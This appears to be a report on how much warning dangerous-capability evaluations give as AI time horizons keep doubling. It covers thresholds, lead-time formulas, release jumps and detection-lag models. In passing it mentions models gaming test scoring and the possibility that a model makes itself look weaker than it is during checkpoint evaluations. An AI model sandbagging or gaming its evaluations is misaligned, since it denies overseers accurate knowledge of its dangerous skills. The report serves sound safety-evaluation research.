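# How much warning capability evaluations give when dangerous skills grow by doublings

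## What it means for an evaluation to give warning

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has a skill that could lead to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network without human help. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, as do independent research groups and government institutes. They test early because safeguards take time to build and will come late if work on them starts only once a model has the dangerous skill.

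Suppose testers find that a new model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that danger begins at tasks that take sixteen hours. The skill has to double four times: to two hours, four, eight, then sixteen. Somebody must choose safeguards and get them working in the time those doublings take. The sixteen-hour threshold is invented for this example, but one hour is about what METR (2026), an evaluation non-profit, estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025.

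### Who tests, and what depends on the result

Developers do much of this testing on their own models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the common methods. The cheapest is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, mostly on automated benchmarks, which takes days. In a "bottleneck assessment", experts identify a skill whose absence keeps most people from causing a particular harm, such as a laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model supplies it. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a worrying level. The most realistic and most expensive tests simulate a large part of the threat. Novices attempt the steps with and without the model's help, or the model attempts a complete multi-step attack in a simulated computer network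 called a cyber range.

METR tests companies' models from the outside. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do too, and that institute also built Inspect, the testing software METR now uses. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo (2024) wanted developers to share internal findings with such institutes as soon as they had them, because they were sharing them late, often only when a model was already going into use.

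Evaluation results help developers decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access to the model, test further or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' published policies. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

### The parts of a warning

In the opening case, sixteen hours is the dangerous threshold, the level of a skill at which a model could cause severe harm unless new safeguards are in place. Skill at one-hour tasks is a precursor capability, a weaker or partial form of the dangerous skill that a test can detect before the model reaches the dangerous threshold. If the developer has decided beforehand that a one-hour result will start a response, one hour is also the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses "alert threshold" for the result on an "early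 warning evaluation" that flags a model close to a critical level. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, uses the terms "pre-hazard thresholds" and "hazardous capability thresholds" instead.

The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous threshold, here four doublings. Lead time is how long the skill takes to cross the buffer. Developers can also state the buffer in time or in effective compute, a single measure of how far they have scaled up a model that adjusts training compute for better algorithms.

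The developer cannot use all of the lead time, because nobody tests every day. The evaluation interval is the longest time, or the largest growth in effective compute, that a developer allows between two rounds of testing. If the skill passes the one-hour alert threshold the day after a round, the developer won't find out until the next round has been run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that one round takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers must check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

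The response time is the time needed after the alert to decide on safeguards and put them in place. Usable warning is the lead time minus the testing delays and the response time. If this is negative, the skill reaches the dangerous threshold before the safeguards are ready. A developer can still avoid the worst outcomes by stopping. The first version of the Google DeepMind framework provided for a hold on deployment or development in that situation, although a hold at one company does not slow the others.

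All of this assumes that the test brings out what the model can do. Elicitation is the work of ensuring this, through prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training. METR first tries a model on a small practice set, picks the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. With weak elicitation, a model that could manage two hours might be measured at one, and one of the four doublings would already be used up. When METR ran the same tasks under two sets of testing software, it estimated 9.2 minutes for the older model GPT-4o under one and 6.0 under the other, a difference of about six tenths of a doubling, with wide error margins on both figures. Elicitation also keeps improving after release, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for skills that users unlock months later with better prompts or tools.

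### How testers obtain a time horizon

The "one hour" in the opening case is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The easiest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average spent a total of 2,529 hours on timed attempts, and the researchers took the geometric mean of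 the successful times as the length of each task. (The ordinary mean, which gives slow attempts more weight, would have made the tasks about 25% longer on average.) Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

The last step is to fit a curve. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers describe the decline with a logistic function. If $t$ is the length of a task, the probability of success is

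$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted separately for each model. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls away on longer tasks. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate $p$ as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which for 80% is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

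*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) lists a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about four. The choice of success rate therefore affects how much warning an evaluation gives. At that ratio, a developer who waits for the 80% horizon to reach one hour will get the alert when the 50% horizon is already near four hours. If the dangerous threshold is a 50% horizon of sixteen hours, about two of the four doublings between one hour and the threshold will already have passed.

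The same curve gives a model with a one-hour horizon a success rate of about 6% on sixteen-hour tasks, if it holds for tasks that long. Whether 6% is harmless depends on the threat. An attacker who can try many times needs only one success, though repetition helps less than the figure suggests. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its own horizon, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts only on the rest.

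Doubling time is how long a measured quantity takes to double. To estimate it for horizons, researchers plot each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

### What a horizon does not mean

The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a task takes a human, and it measures the task's difficulty. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not mean that the model works alone for an hour. The human in the comparison is new to the project, closer to a freelancer than to an engineer who knows the code. A one-hour horizon also does not mean that one can hand over every shorter task, since the model fails half its attempts at one-hour tasks and some work needs success rates of 98% or more, as METR (2026) pointed out in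 a note on common misreadings.

A time horizon applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. According to METR's note, horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. Results differ again for work that needs judgment, such as designing new evaluations. METR asked models to do this for its November 2026 update, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models were "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore at best indirect evidence about skill in other fields, such as laboratory biology.

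In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wonders whether measuring AI capability by task length starts to break down at several weeks of work, because people split projects of that size into shorter pieces.

Evaluations also measure a skill's level imprecisely, which makes warning harder because an alert depends on the level as well as the growth rate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which puts the model between 3.2 and 4.9 doublings below a sixteen-hour threshold. Measurements are even weaker at the upper end of the scale. In the task set that METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had lengths based on people doing them, and the other lengths were estimates. METR called readings above sixteen hours unreliable on that set, so a developer using it would have had trouble confirming that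 a model had reached the dangerous threshold in the opening case.

### A fixed buffer and a faster clock

If a developer sets the alert at one hour and the dangerous threshold at sixteen, the skill must double four times to get from one to the other. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, which has shortened. In January 2026 METR estimated it at about 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The table shows the opening case with the older doubling time of seven months and with one of 3.6 months, midway between the two newer estimates. It assumes a round of testing every six months, two weeks to run it and nine months to respond. It also assumes bad timing, with the skill passing one hour just after a round. The delays are illustrative.

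| Months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time (four doublings) | 28 | 14.4 |
| Wait for the next round | 6 | 6 |
| Running the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response time | 9 | 9 |
| Usable warning | 12.5 | −1.1 |

When dangerous skills grow by doublings, safeguards that would have been ready with a year to spare can arrive a month late, even with the same thresholds, the same schedule and equally diligent staff. The rest of this report is about how much warning evaluations can give under such growth, and whether testing and response can speed up to match.

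Setting the alert threshold lower would give earlier warning but cause more false alarms. If a skill doubles every 3.6 months, learning of the danger one six-month testing round late uses up 1.7 of the four doublings. A false alarm uses expert labour and may delay the release of a model that was never close to dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to test too many models, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an extra test. That argument is persuasive for extra tests but less clearly right when the alert stops a product, and a company that has stopped one unnecessarily may hesitate the next time.

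A lower threshold may also give less warning than it appears to. Moving the alert from one hour to fifteen minutes nominally adds two doublings of warning. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks between about two and thirty minutes long are nearly equal in difficulty for AI models. A model could therefore go from fifteen minutes to thirty with very little gain in ability.

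## The arithmetic of lead time under doubling, logistic and jump-like growth

### Steady doubling

The warning times in the opening case all come from one short formula. Call the alert threshold $A$ and the dangerous threshold $D$. If a skill reaches $A$ today and doubles every $T$ months, its level after $t$ months is $A \times 2^{t/T}$. It reaches $D$ when $2^{t/T} = D/A$, so the lead time is

$$L = T \log_2 \frac{D}{A}$$

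The logarithm counts the doublings in the safety buffer, four in the opening case. To get the usable warning $W$, subtract the evaluation interval $I$, the time $E$ that a round of testing takes, and the response time $R$:

$$W = T \log_2 \frac{D}{A} - (I + E + R)$$

If the response time in the earlier table is cut from nine months to six and the other illustrative delays stay the same, the delays total 12.5 months. The usable warning is then 15.5 months at a doubling time of seven months, but only 1.9 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

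So growth that is roughly twice as fast removes almost nine tenths of the warning. With these delays and four doublings of buffer, the warning falls to zero at a doubling time of 3.1 months. At METR's lower estimate of 2.9 months, the safeguards would be 0.9 months late.

Subtracting the whole evaluation interval assumes the worst case, in which the skill passes the alert threshold just after a round. If the skill is equally likely to pass the threshold at any point between rounds, the average wait for the next round is three months, and the average usable warning is three months longer than in the worst case. A developer who plans on the average will get less warning than that about half the time.

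Under this formula, cutting the response time by a month gains a month at any rate of growth. Halving the alert threshold gains one doubling time, which is seven months in the slower case and 3.6 in the faster one. A wider buffer therefore adds less time when growth is faster, which is when the developer needs it more.

To find the smallest buffer that avoids negative warning, set $W$ to zero and solve for the ratio of the two thresholds:

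$$\frac{D}{A} = 2^{(I+E+R)/T}$$

For delays of 12.5 months, the required ratio is about 3.4-fold at a seven-month doubling time and 11-fold at 3.6 months. If danger begins at sixteen hours, the alert must be set no higher than 4.6 hours in the first case and 1.4 hours in the second. The ratio grows exponentially with the delay, so another six months of response time would raise it to about 6-fold in the slower case and 35-fold in the faster one. A 35-fold ratio puts the alert at 27 minutes, inside the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for models than shorter ones.

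Errors in the measured capability level can also be counted in doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the differences between individuals, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at the faster rate, which is more than twice the usable warning that was left. Such an error largely cancels in the ratio $D/A$ if testers measure both thresholds on the same tasks, but not if the dangerous threshold comes from another source, such as an expert's estimate of how much skilled work an attack takes.

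The calculation needs the doubling time of the skill in question, which perhaps nobody has measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found acceleration on three measures, but these lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have put in the most effort. The 3.6-month doubling time may be too short for laboratory biology, but it is a reasonable working figure for skills close to software, such as breaking into networks.

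### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The calculations so far keep $T$ fixed while the skill crosses the buffer. This may not hold, because AI models now do part of the research that produces the next models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this effect from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

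Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $T$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as its predecessor, a buffer of $b$ doublings lasts

$$L = T(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{b-1}) = T\,\frac{1 - r^b}{1 - r}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and four doublings, this is $3.44T$, compared with $4T$ under the constant-rate formula. The table adds the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. Delays are again 12.5 months.

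| Usable warning, in months | First doubling takes 7 months | First doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes the same time | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Each takes 10% less than the last | 11.6 | −0.1 |
| Each takes 10% more than the last | 20.0 | 4.2 |

The slower case loses more months, but only the faster one ends up below zero. Wider buffers lose a larger share of their lead time. At $r = 0.9$, a buffer of ten doublings loses 35%, while a buffer of four loses 14%. Taken literally, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into $10T$ months at this $r$, so the doubling time must stop shrinking at some point.

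The 10% is illustrative, but one observer's estimates imply a similar rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At face value, that is a fall of about 13% per doubling, although two figures are weak evidence of a trend.

Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, so growth had not slowed by then.

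### From effective compute to months

To turn a buffer or an evaluation interval stated as a multiple $M$ of effective compute into months, one needs the factor $g$ by which effective compute grows in a year:

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}$$

*How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, a 2025 essay, cites Epoch AI's historical estimate of around threefold growth a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 15 months and a tenfold increase takes 25 months. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, an illustrative figure, the same increases would take 7 and 12 months.

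This gives the time until the next test but not how much the skill grows in that time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points to analyses in which the time horizon rises as a power of training compute, so growth between tests depends heavily on the exponent. Effective compute that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months. If horizons double every seven months, a developer who tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute will find the horizon about 4.5 times longer each time. If horizons double every 3.6 months with the same growth in compute, the horizon will be about 18 times longer. A model could then cross the whole buffer from one hour to sixteen between two tests, even if the developer follows its schedule exactly.

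That may be too pessimistic, because faster growth in effective compute may be part of why horizons are growing faster. If so, a testing interval stated in effective compute would automatically shorten in calendar time, which is the advantage of stating it that way. But if developers leave an improvement out of their estimate of effective compute, such as a better training method applied late in development, the skill rises without bringing the next test any closer.

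### A ceiling on the skill

Many growing quantities eventually level off. A logistic curve describes a skill that grows almost exponentially at first, slows as it nears a ceiling $K$, and never passes it:

$$c(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-rt}}$$

Here $t$ runs from the moment the skill reaches half its ceiling, and $r$ is now the early growth rate, so that the early doubling time is $T = \ln 2 / r$. If the alert threshold is a fraction $a$ of the ceiling and the dangerous threshold a fraction $d$, the lead time is

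$$L = \frac{T}{\ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{d}{1-d} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}\right)$$

Under logistic growth, a skill takes 4.2 early doubling times to go from 5% to 50% of its ceiling. An exponential projection at the early rate covers the same tenfold increase in 3.3 doubling times. The ceiling therefore adds 6.5 months of lead time if the early doubling time is seven months, and 3.3 months if it is 3.6 months. It adds more if the dangerous threshold is closer to the ceiling: going from 5% to 90% takes 7.4 early doubling times, against 4.2 on the exponential projection. If the threshold is above the ceiling, the skill never reaches it.

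A developer can't safely count on any of this extra time, because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. At 5% of its ceiling, a skill grows only 5% more slowly than it would without a ceiling. METR's estimate of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023 had an interval of 107 to 161 days, so a 5% slowdown would be undetectable. By the time growth has slowed by half, which might be noticeable, the skill is at 50% of its ceiling and has already reached the dangerous threshold in this example. METR says it has seen no slowing in horizons, and that a logistic curve fitted only to the early part can give "wildly different asymptotes" after small changes in the data. If a developer assumes exponential growth, safeguards may be ready earlier than necessary, which costs money and perhaps delays a product, but a developer who assumes a ceiling that isn't there loses the warning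 time.

### A ceiling on the score

A test score can flatten while the skill behind it keeps doubling. Take a test made up only of sixteen-hour tasks, and suppose the logistic curve from METR's method holds with a slope $\beta$ of 1. As the time horizon doubles at a steady rate from one hour to 128 hours, the score goes through 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. Someone who watches only the score will see progress speed up and then fade, and may wrongly conclude that the skill has stopped improving when the score is just nearing its maximum.

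A developer could place the alert at a low score on the dangerous tasks themselves, say 10%, and treat 50% as the dangerous threshold. The lead time is then the number of doublings in the horizon between those two scores. At a 10% score, $(t/h)^\beta$ equals 9, and at 50% it equals 1, so the horizon has to double $\log_2 9 / \beta$ times. One model's 50% and 80% horizons are enough to find the slope, because their ratio is $4^{1/\beta}$. Substituting this gives the number of doublings $n$:

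$$n = \frac{\log_2 9}{2} \times \log_2 \frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}} \approx 1.58 \times \log_2 \frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}}$$

The 50% and 80% horizons have to come from the same METR release, since METR later changed the tasks and the estimates moved. In the March 2025 release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, and the slope fitted to them gives 3.1 doublings of lead time. That is about 22 months at a doubling time of seven months and 11 months at 3.6. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives 3.2 to 4.1 doublings. The calculation assumes that later models have longer horizons but the same slope.

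It also depends on the part of the curve that testers know least well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord fitted METR's data with a simpler rule, under which a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and the chance of success on a task twice as long is the square of the chance on the original. Under this rule, going from 10% to 50% success takes 1.7 doublings, about half as many as under METR's curve. At the faster rate, this cuts the lead time from 11 months to 6.

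According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. Later analyses fitted Weibull curves, which allow the rate to rise or fall during a task, and found that it falls. The shape parameters reported for leading models, between 0.6 and 0.9, correspond to a lead time of 1.9 to 2.9 doublings. Zhao disputes what these fits show about individual tasks. A falling rate could also appear if every task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were easier than others, since the very long tasks that models still complete would mostly be the easy ones. This dispute doesn't affect lead time, because a developer who tracks the average score only needs the right average curve. The choice of curve does matter, because the curves all pass through the same 50% point but differ at low scores, where an early alert has to be set. A cautious developer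 would plan on two doublings here and not count on a third.

If an attack requires very high reliability, models will take longer to reach the dangerous threshold. Under Ord's constant-rate model, a 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, a gap of roughly six doublings. Ord estimates that closing this gap takes about four years with a seven-month doubling time, and it would take closer to two years if the doubling time were 3.6 months. This extra time exists only if one failure ruins the attack.

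### How steady improvement can look sudden

The same difference between skill and score can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model completes each step independently with probability $p$, it completes the attack with probability $p^{32}$.

| Success per step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
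| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A rise in the success rate per step from 90% to 98% might attract no attention, but it takes the whole attack from rarely succeeding to succeeding about half the time. At 90% per step, twenty attempts at the full attack would all fail about half the time, and testers could conclude that the model lacks the skill. They would have anticipated the jump if they had tracked the error rate per step, which falls fivefold between those two rows.

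*Two AI Metrics Diverged* uses this mechanism to connect a bounded measure with an unbounded one. If a task has $n$ independent steps and each fails with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the longest task that a model completes at a fixed success rate is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, and the same progress can raise the horizon without limit while success per step stays capped at 100%. This would also explain why horizons grow by doublings, since error rates tend to fall as a power of compute and compute has grown exponentially. Going from 90% to 98% success per step multiplies the horizon by a little over five, or 2.4 doublings. That takes about 17 months at a seven-month doubling time and about 9 months at a 3.6-month doubling time, which is slow enough for a warning if testers track the right quantity.

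Treating steps as independent is a simplification. In four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps and compared accuracy on the opening steps that the short and long versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the long version every time, and the longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. A model that manages 98% of steps on short exercises may therefore do worse than 52% on the full attack. However, a model that detects and repairs failed steps does better than the formula predicts. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and saw clear improvement in this ability. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 2 of 32 by the later model o1. Step tests are useful for early warning, but multiplying their results together gives only a rough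 forecast of success on the full attack.

### Progress that arrives in releases

Real jumps are also possible, because users and outside testers only see a new skill once a model is released. Suppose a new leading model appears every $\Delta$ months, and the skill stays constant between releases. To match a doubling time of $T$, the average release must raise the skill by $m = \Delta/T$ doublings. Some releases will add less and some much more. A simple assumption is that step sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which larger steps are steadily rarer.

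This distribution has no memory. Once a release has passed the alert threshold, the distance by which it overshoots follows the same distribution as a fresh step. The probability that it also clears a buffer of $b$ doublings, leaving no lead time at all, is therefore

$$P = e^{-b/m} = e^{-bT/\Delta}$$

The lead time under smooth growth is $bT$, so the risk depends on how many release gaps fit into it. The table's four-month gap is also illustrative.

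| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average step, in doublings | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| Chance that one release passes both thresholds, 2-doubling buffer | 3% | 17% |
| The same for a 4-doubling buffer | 0.1% | 3% |
| Buffer that keeps this chance at 1%, in doublings | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Jumps can make a warning come too late even when no single release clears the whole buffer. In this model the average lead time equals the smooth formula's result, but each lead time is a whole number of release gaps and can be far from the average. With four doublings of buffer and a 3.6-month doubling time, the lead time averages 14.4 months but has a 52% chance of being shorter than the 12.5 months of delays. At a seven-month doubling time, that chance is 8%. Testing every new model before release would remove the six-month wait for the next round of testing, which lowers the chance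 of being late to about 13% in the faster case and under 1% in the slower one.

Actual releases give some idea of whether the assumed step sizes are reasonable. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives horizons on a separate machine-learning benchmark for ten leading models, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The nine steps between them average 0.7 doublings, and the largest, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview, is about 1.7. None would have exceeded a two-doubling buffer, whereas under the exponential distribution the expected number of such steps in nine is about 0.5. The real steps were somewhat more even than the model assumes, but nine are too few to show much about an event expected once in fifteen releases. They also come from several companies. Each company's releases are further apart, so a developer that compares a new model only with its own previous one should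 expect larger steps.

Results on METR's tasks are similar but noisier. Cotra notes that the measured horizon rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is 1.3 doublings, but the interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true step could have been almost nothing or well over three doublings. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt reported that the year's progress had involved no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and several had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was a real possibility.

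### How large a breakthrough would have to be

An optimist could still argue that a wide enough buffer is safe, because a jump large enough to erase it would be unprecedented. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* quantifies this argument. It considers only catastrophes that AI systems cause on their own and that kill at least 100 million people, and it assumes that these require a time horizon of at least one working year, or 2,000 hours. The best models at the time had time horizons of about two hours, a thousandfold short of that threshold. Closing the gap would take ten doublings, or five years at the half-year doubling time the essay uses. Closing it in six months would require progress to be ten times faster.

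The essay then looks for breakthroughs of that size. Its main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that transformers made training 10 to 50 times more efficient, equates this to 9 to 15 months of ordinary progress, and concludes that about five such inventions would have to arrive within half a year. Even the transformer took two years to go from the original paper to a large model like GPT-2. As a counterexample, the essay credits AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, with at least five years of progress in a short time, but in one narrow field. A similar leap in programming could automate AI research and speed up everything else. Allowing for that and for unknowns, the essay estimates a probability of around 3% that a one-year horizon is reached within six months.

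The essay's conversion of the transformer's efficiency gain into months of progress looks wrong. At the essay's own growth rate of threefold a year, a 10- to 50-fold gain in efficiency is worth 25 to 43 months. The essay's figures are about a third of that, apparently because it multiplies by the one-third share of progress that it attributes to better algorithms. But a gain in efficiency raises effective compute by the full amount, whatever share of progress usually comes from algorithms. A footnote in the essay also expresses doubt that transformers were worth so little. With the corrected figures, two or three inventions of that size would amount to five years of progress. That is still a lot to expect in six months, but much more plausible than five such inventions.

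The gap has also shrunk. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The two sets are not strictly comparable, but going from 27 hours to 2,000 would take about six doublings, or 22 months at the current rate, even without a breakthrough.

Commenters on the essay disputed its 2,000-hour threshold. One objected that many year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, so the relevant length is that of the hardest piece that can't be split up. On this view, models with reliable one-month horizons might face no limit from task length that people don't also face. The commenter gave the example of a coordinated cyberattack on infrastructure around the world, which could kill on the essay's scale without requiring any very long task. If the threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, the remaining buffer is 2.6 doublings, or about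 nine months. If it is a 40-hour week, two months remain. The objection is strong for warning in general, because the essay deliberately leaves out people who misuse AI, and developers set many of their thresholds with such people in mind.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an example of a jump of several years. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can do when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, which seems to put it about three years ahead of the forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even the bottom of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. This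 is one skill under an unusual restriction, and the forecast may have been too low. Still, the result shows that a measured skill can move years ahead of a steady trend within months of the last data point.

The argument from precedent therefore supports a buffer of ten doublings but gives little support for a buffer of two or three. In the release model, with the faster doubling time and four months between releases, about one release in 8,000 crosses a buffer of ten doublings. That estimate depends on the assumed distribution, which describes ordinary releases and would miss a jump like AlphaFold. The essay finally argues that a company would notice a tenfold rise before a thousandfold one, as long as no large jump falls between two checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). It concedes that this could fail if the company measures too rarely or if the model can make itself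 look weaker than it is.

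## Simulations of how late a testing programme notices a crossing

The formula for usable warning assumes that each round of testing detects every skill above the alert threshold. Real tests can miss a skill, because the test set may contain no tasks that are hard enough or nobody may have designed a test for that level of the skill. The alert then comes even later than the formula predicts. The detection lag is the time between a skill passing a threshold and testers noticing. A lag at the alert threshold shortens the lead time, and if the lag is measured from the dangerous threshold, the AI model is already dangerous when it begins.

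### Tests on a single scale

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out this lag for an idealised testing programme. They place all dangers on one scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Tests for levels above the AI model's true level never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

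Test sensitivity, $r(y)$, is the rate at which the tests detect danger per unit of the scale around level $y$. Over a very short stretch of the scale, of length $dy$, they detect the danger with probability $r(y)\,dy$ and otherwise miss it. For the estimate to be no higher than some level $\hat{y}$, the tests must miss on every stretch between $\hat{y}$ and the true level $y_t$. Multiplying those chances together gives

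$$F(\hat{y}) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat{y}}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, for example, the chance of missing everything in the top two units is $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

Bova and colleagues judge a programme by three measures. Bias is the average estimate minus the true level. Detection likelihood is the chance that the estimate has reached a given threshold once the true level has passed it. Expected lag is the average delay between a crossing and its detection, counting only crossings that the tests detect.

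### Even and uneven coverage

In the simplest example, the threshold is at 5, danger rises by one unit per time step, and sensitivity is the same across the scale. A strong programme, with four times the sensitivity of a weak one, notices the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. The weak programme takes 1.5 steps on average and has a probability of just under 0.1 of missing the crossing altogether. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. Bias settles at one divided by the sensitivity, so the strong programme's estimate is eventually half a unit too low and the weak programme's is two units too low.

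Bova and colleagues then lower sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had funded harder tests. They also model the reverse, with low sensitivity below level 6 and high sensitivity above it. The table shows all three cases, recomputed from the same sensitivities, with lags in time steps.

| Coverage | Strong: chance of missing | Strong: lag if noticed | Weak: chance of missing | Weak: lag if noticed |
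|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | under 0.1% | 0.50 | 8% | 1.55 |
| Thin above 6 | 9% | 0.47 | 41% | 1.27 |
| Thin below 6 | under 0.1% | 1.40 | 12% | 2.17 |

When testing becomes sparser above 6, the weak programme misses the crossing five times as often. Its average lag still gets shorter, because crossings it would have noticed late now go unnoticed and are not counted. A government that judged its testers by the delays in known cases could therefore rate a programme more highly after it had got worse.

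In the reversed case, a crossing at 5 mostly goes unnoticed until the skill reaches 6, where the good tests begin. The larger problem is that testers underestimate the skill before then. With a sensitivity of 0.1 up to the threshold, the average estimate is about 1.1 when the true level is 5, so testers would believe the danger was still far off. Results are worst when the threshold is above the point where testing becomes sparse, with both programmes missing more than 80% of crossings.

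All these sensitivities are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, and found it too difficult to infer real sensitivities from them, so the comparisons between cases are more useful than the percentages.

### Why tests need to cover the whole approach

If money is short, a developer might concentrate on tests just above what current models can do. Testers then judge where current models stand from earlier estimates. Those estimates were too low, so the new tests are also set too low, and the error grows from round to round. It grows faster if danger starts to rise more steeply. Some testing schedules have a similar problem, because new tests depend on someone first noticing new capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer that promises new tests when a model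 shows "meaningful new capabilities". By the time anyone notices a jump, it may be too large for safeguards to catch up.

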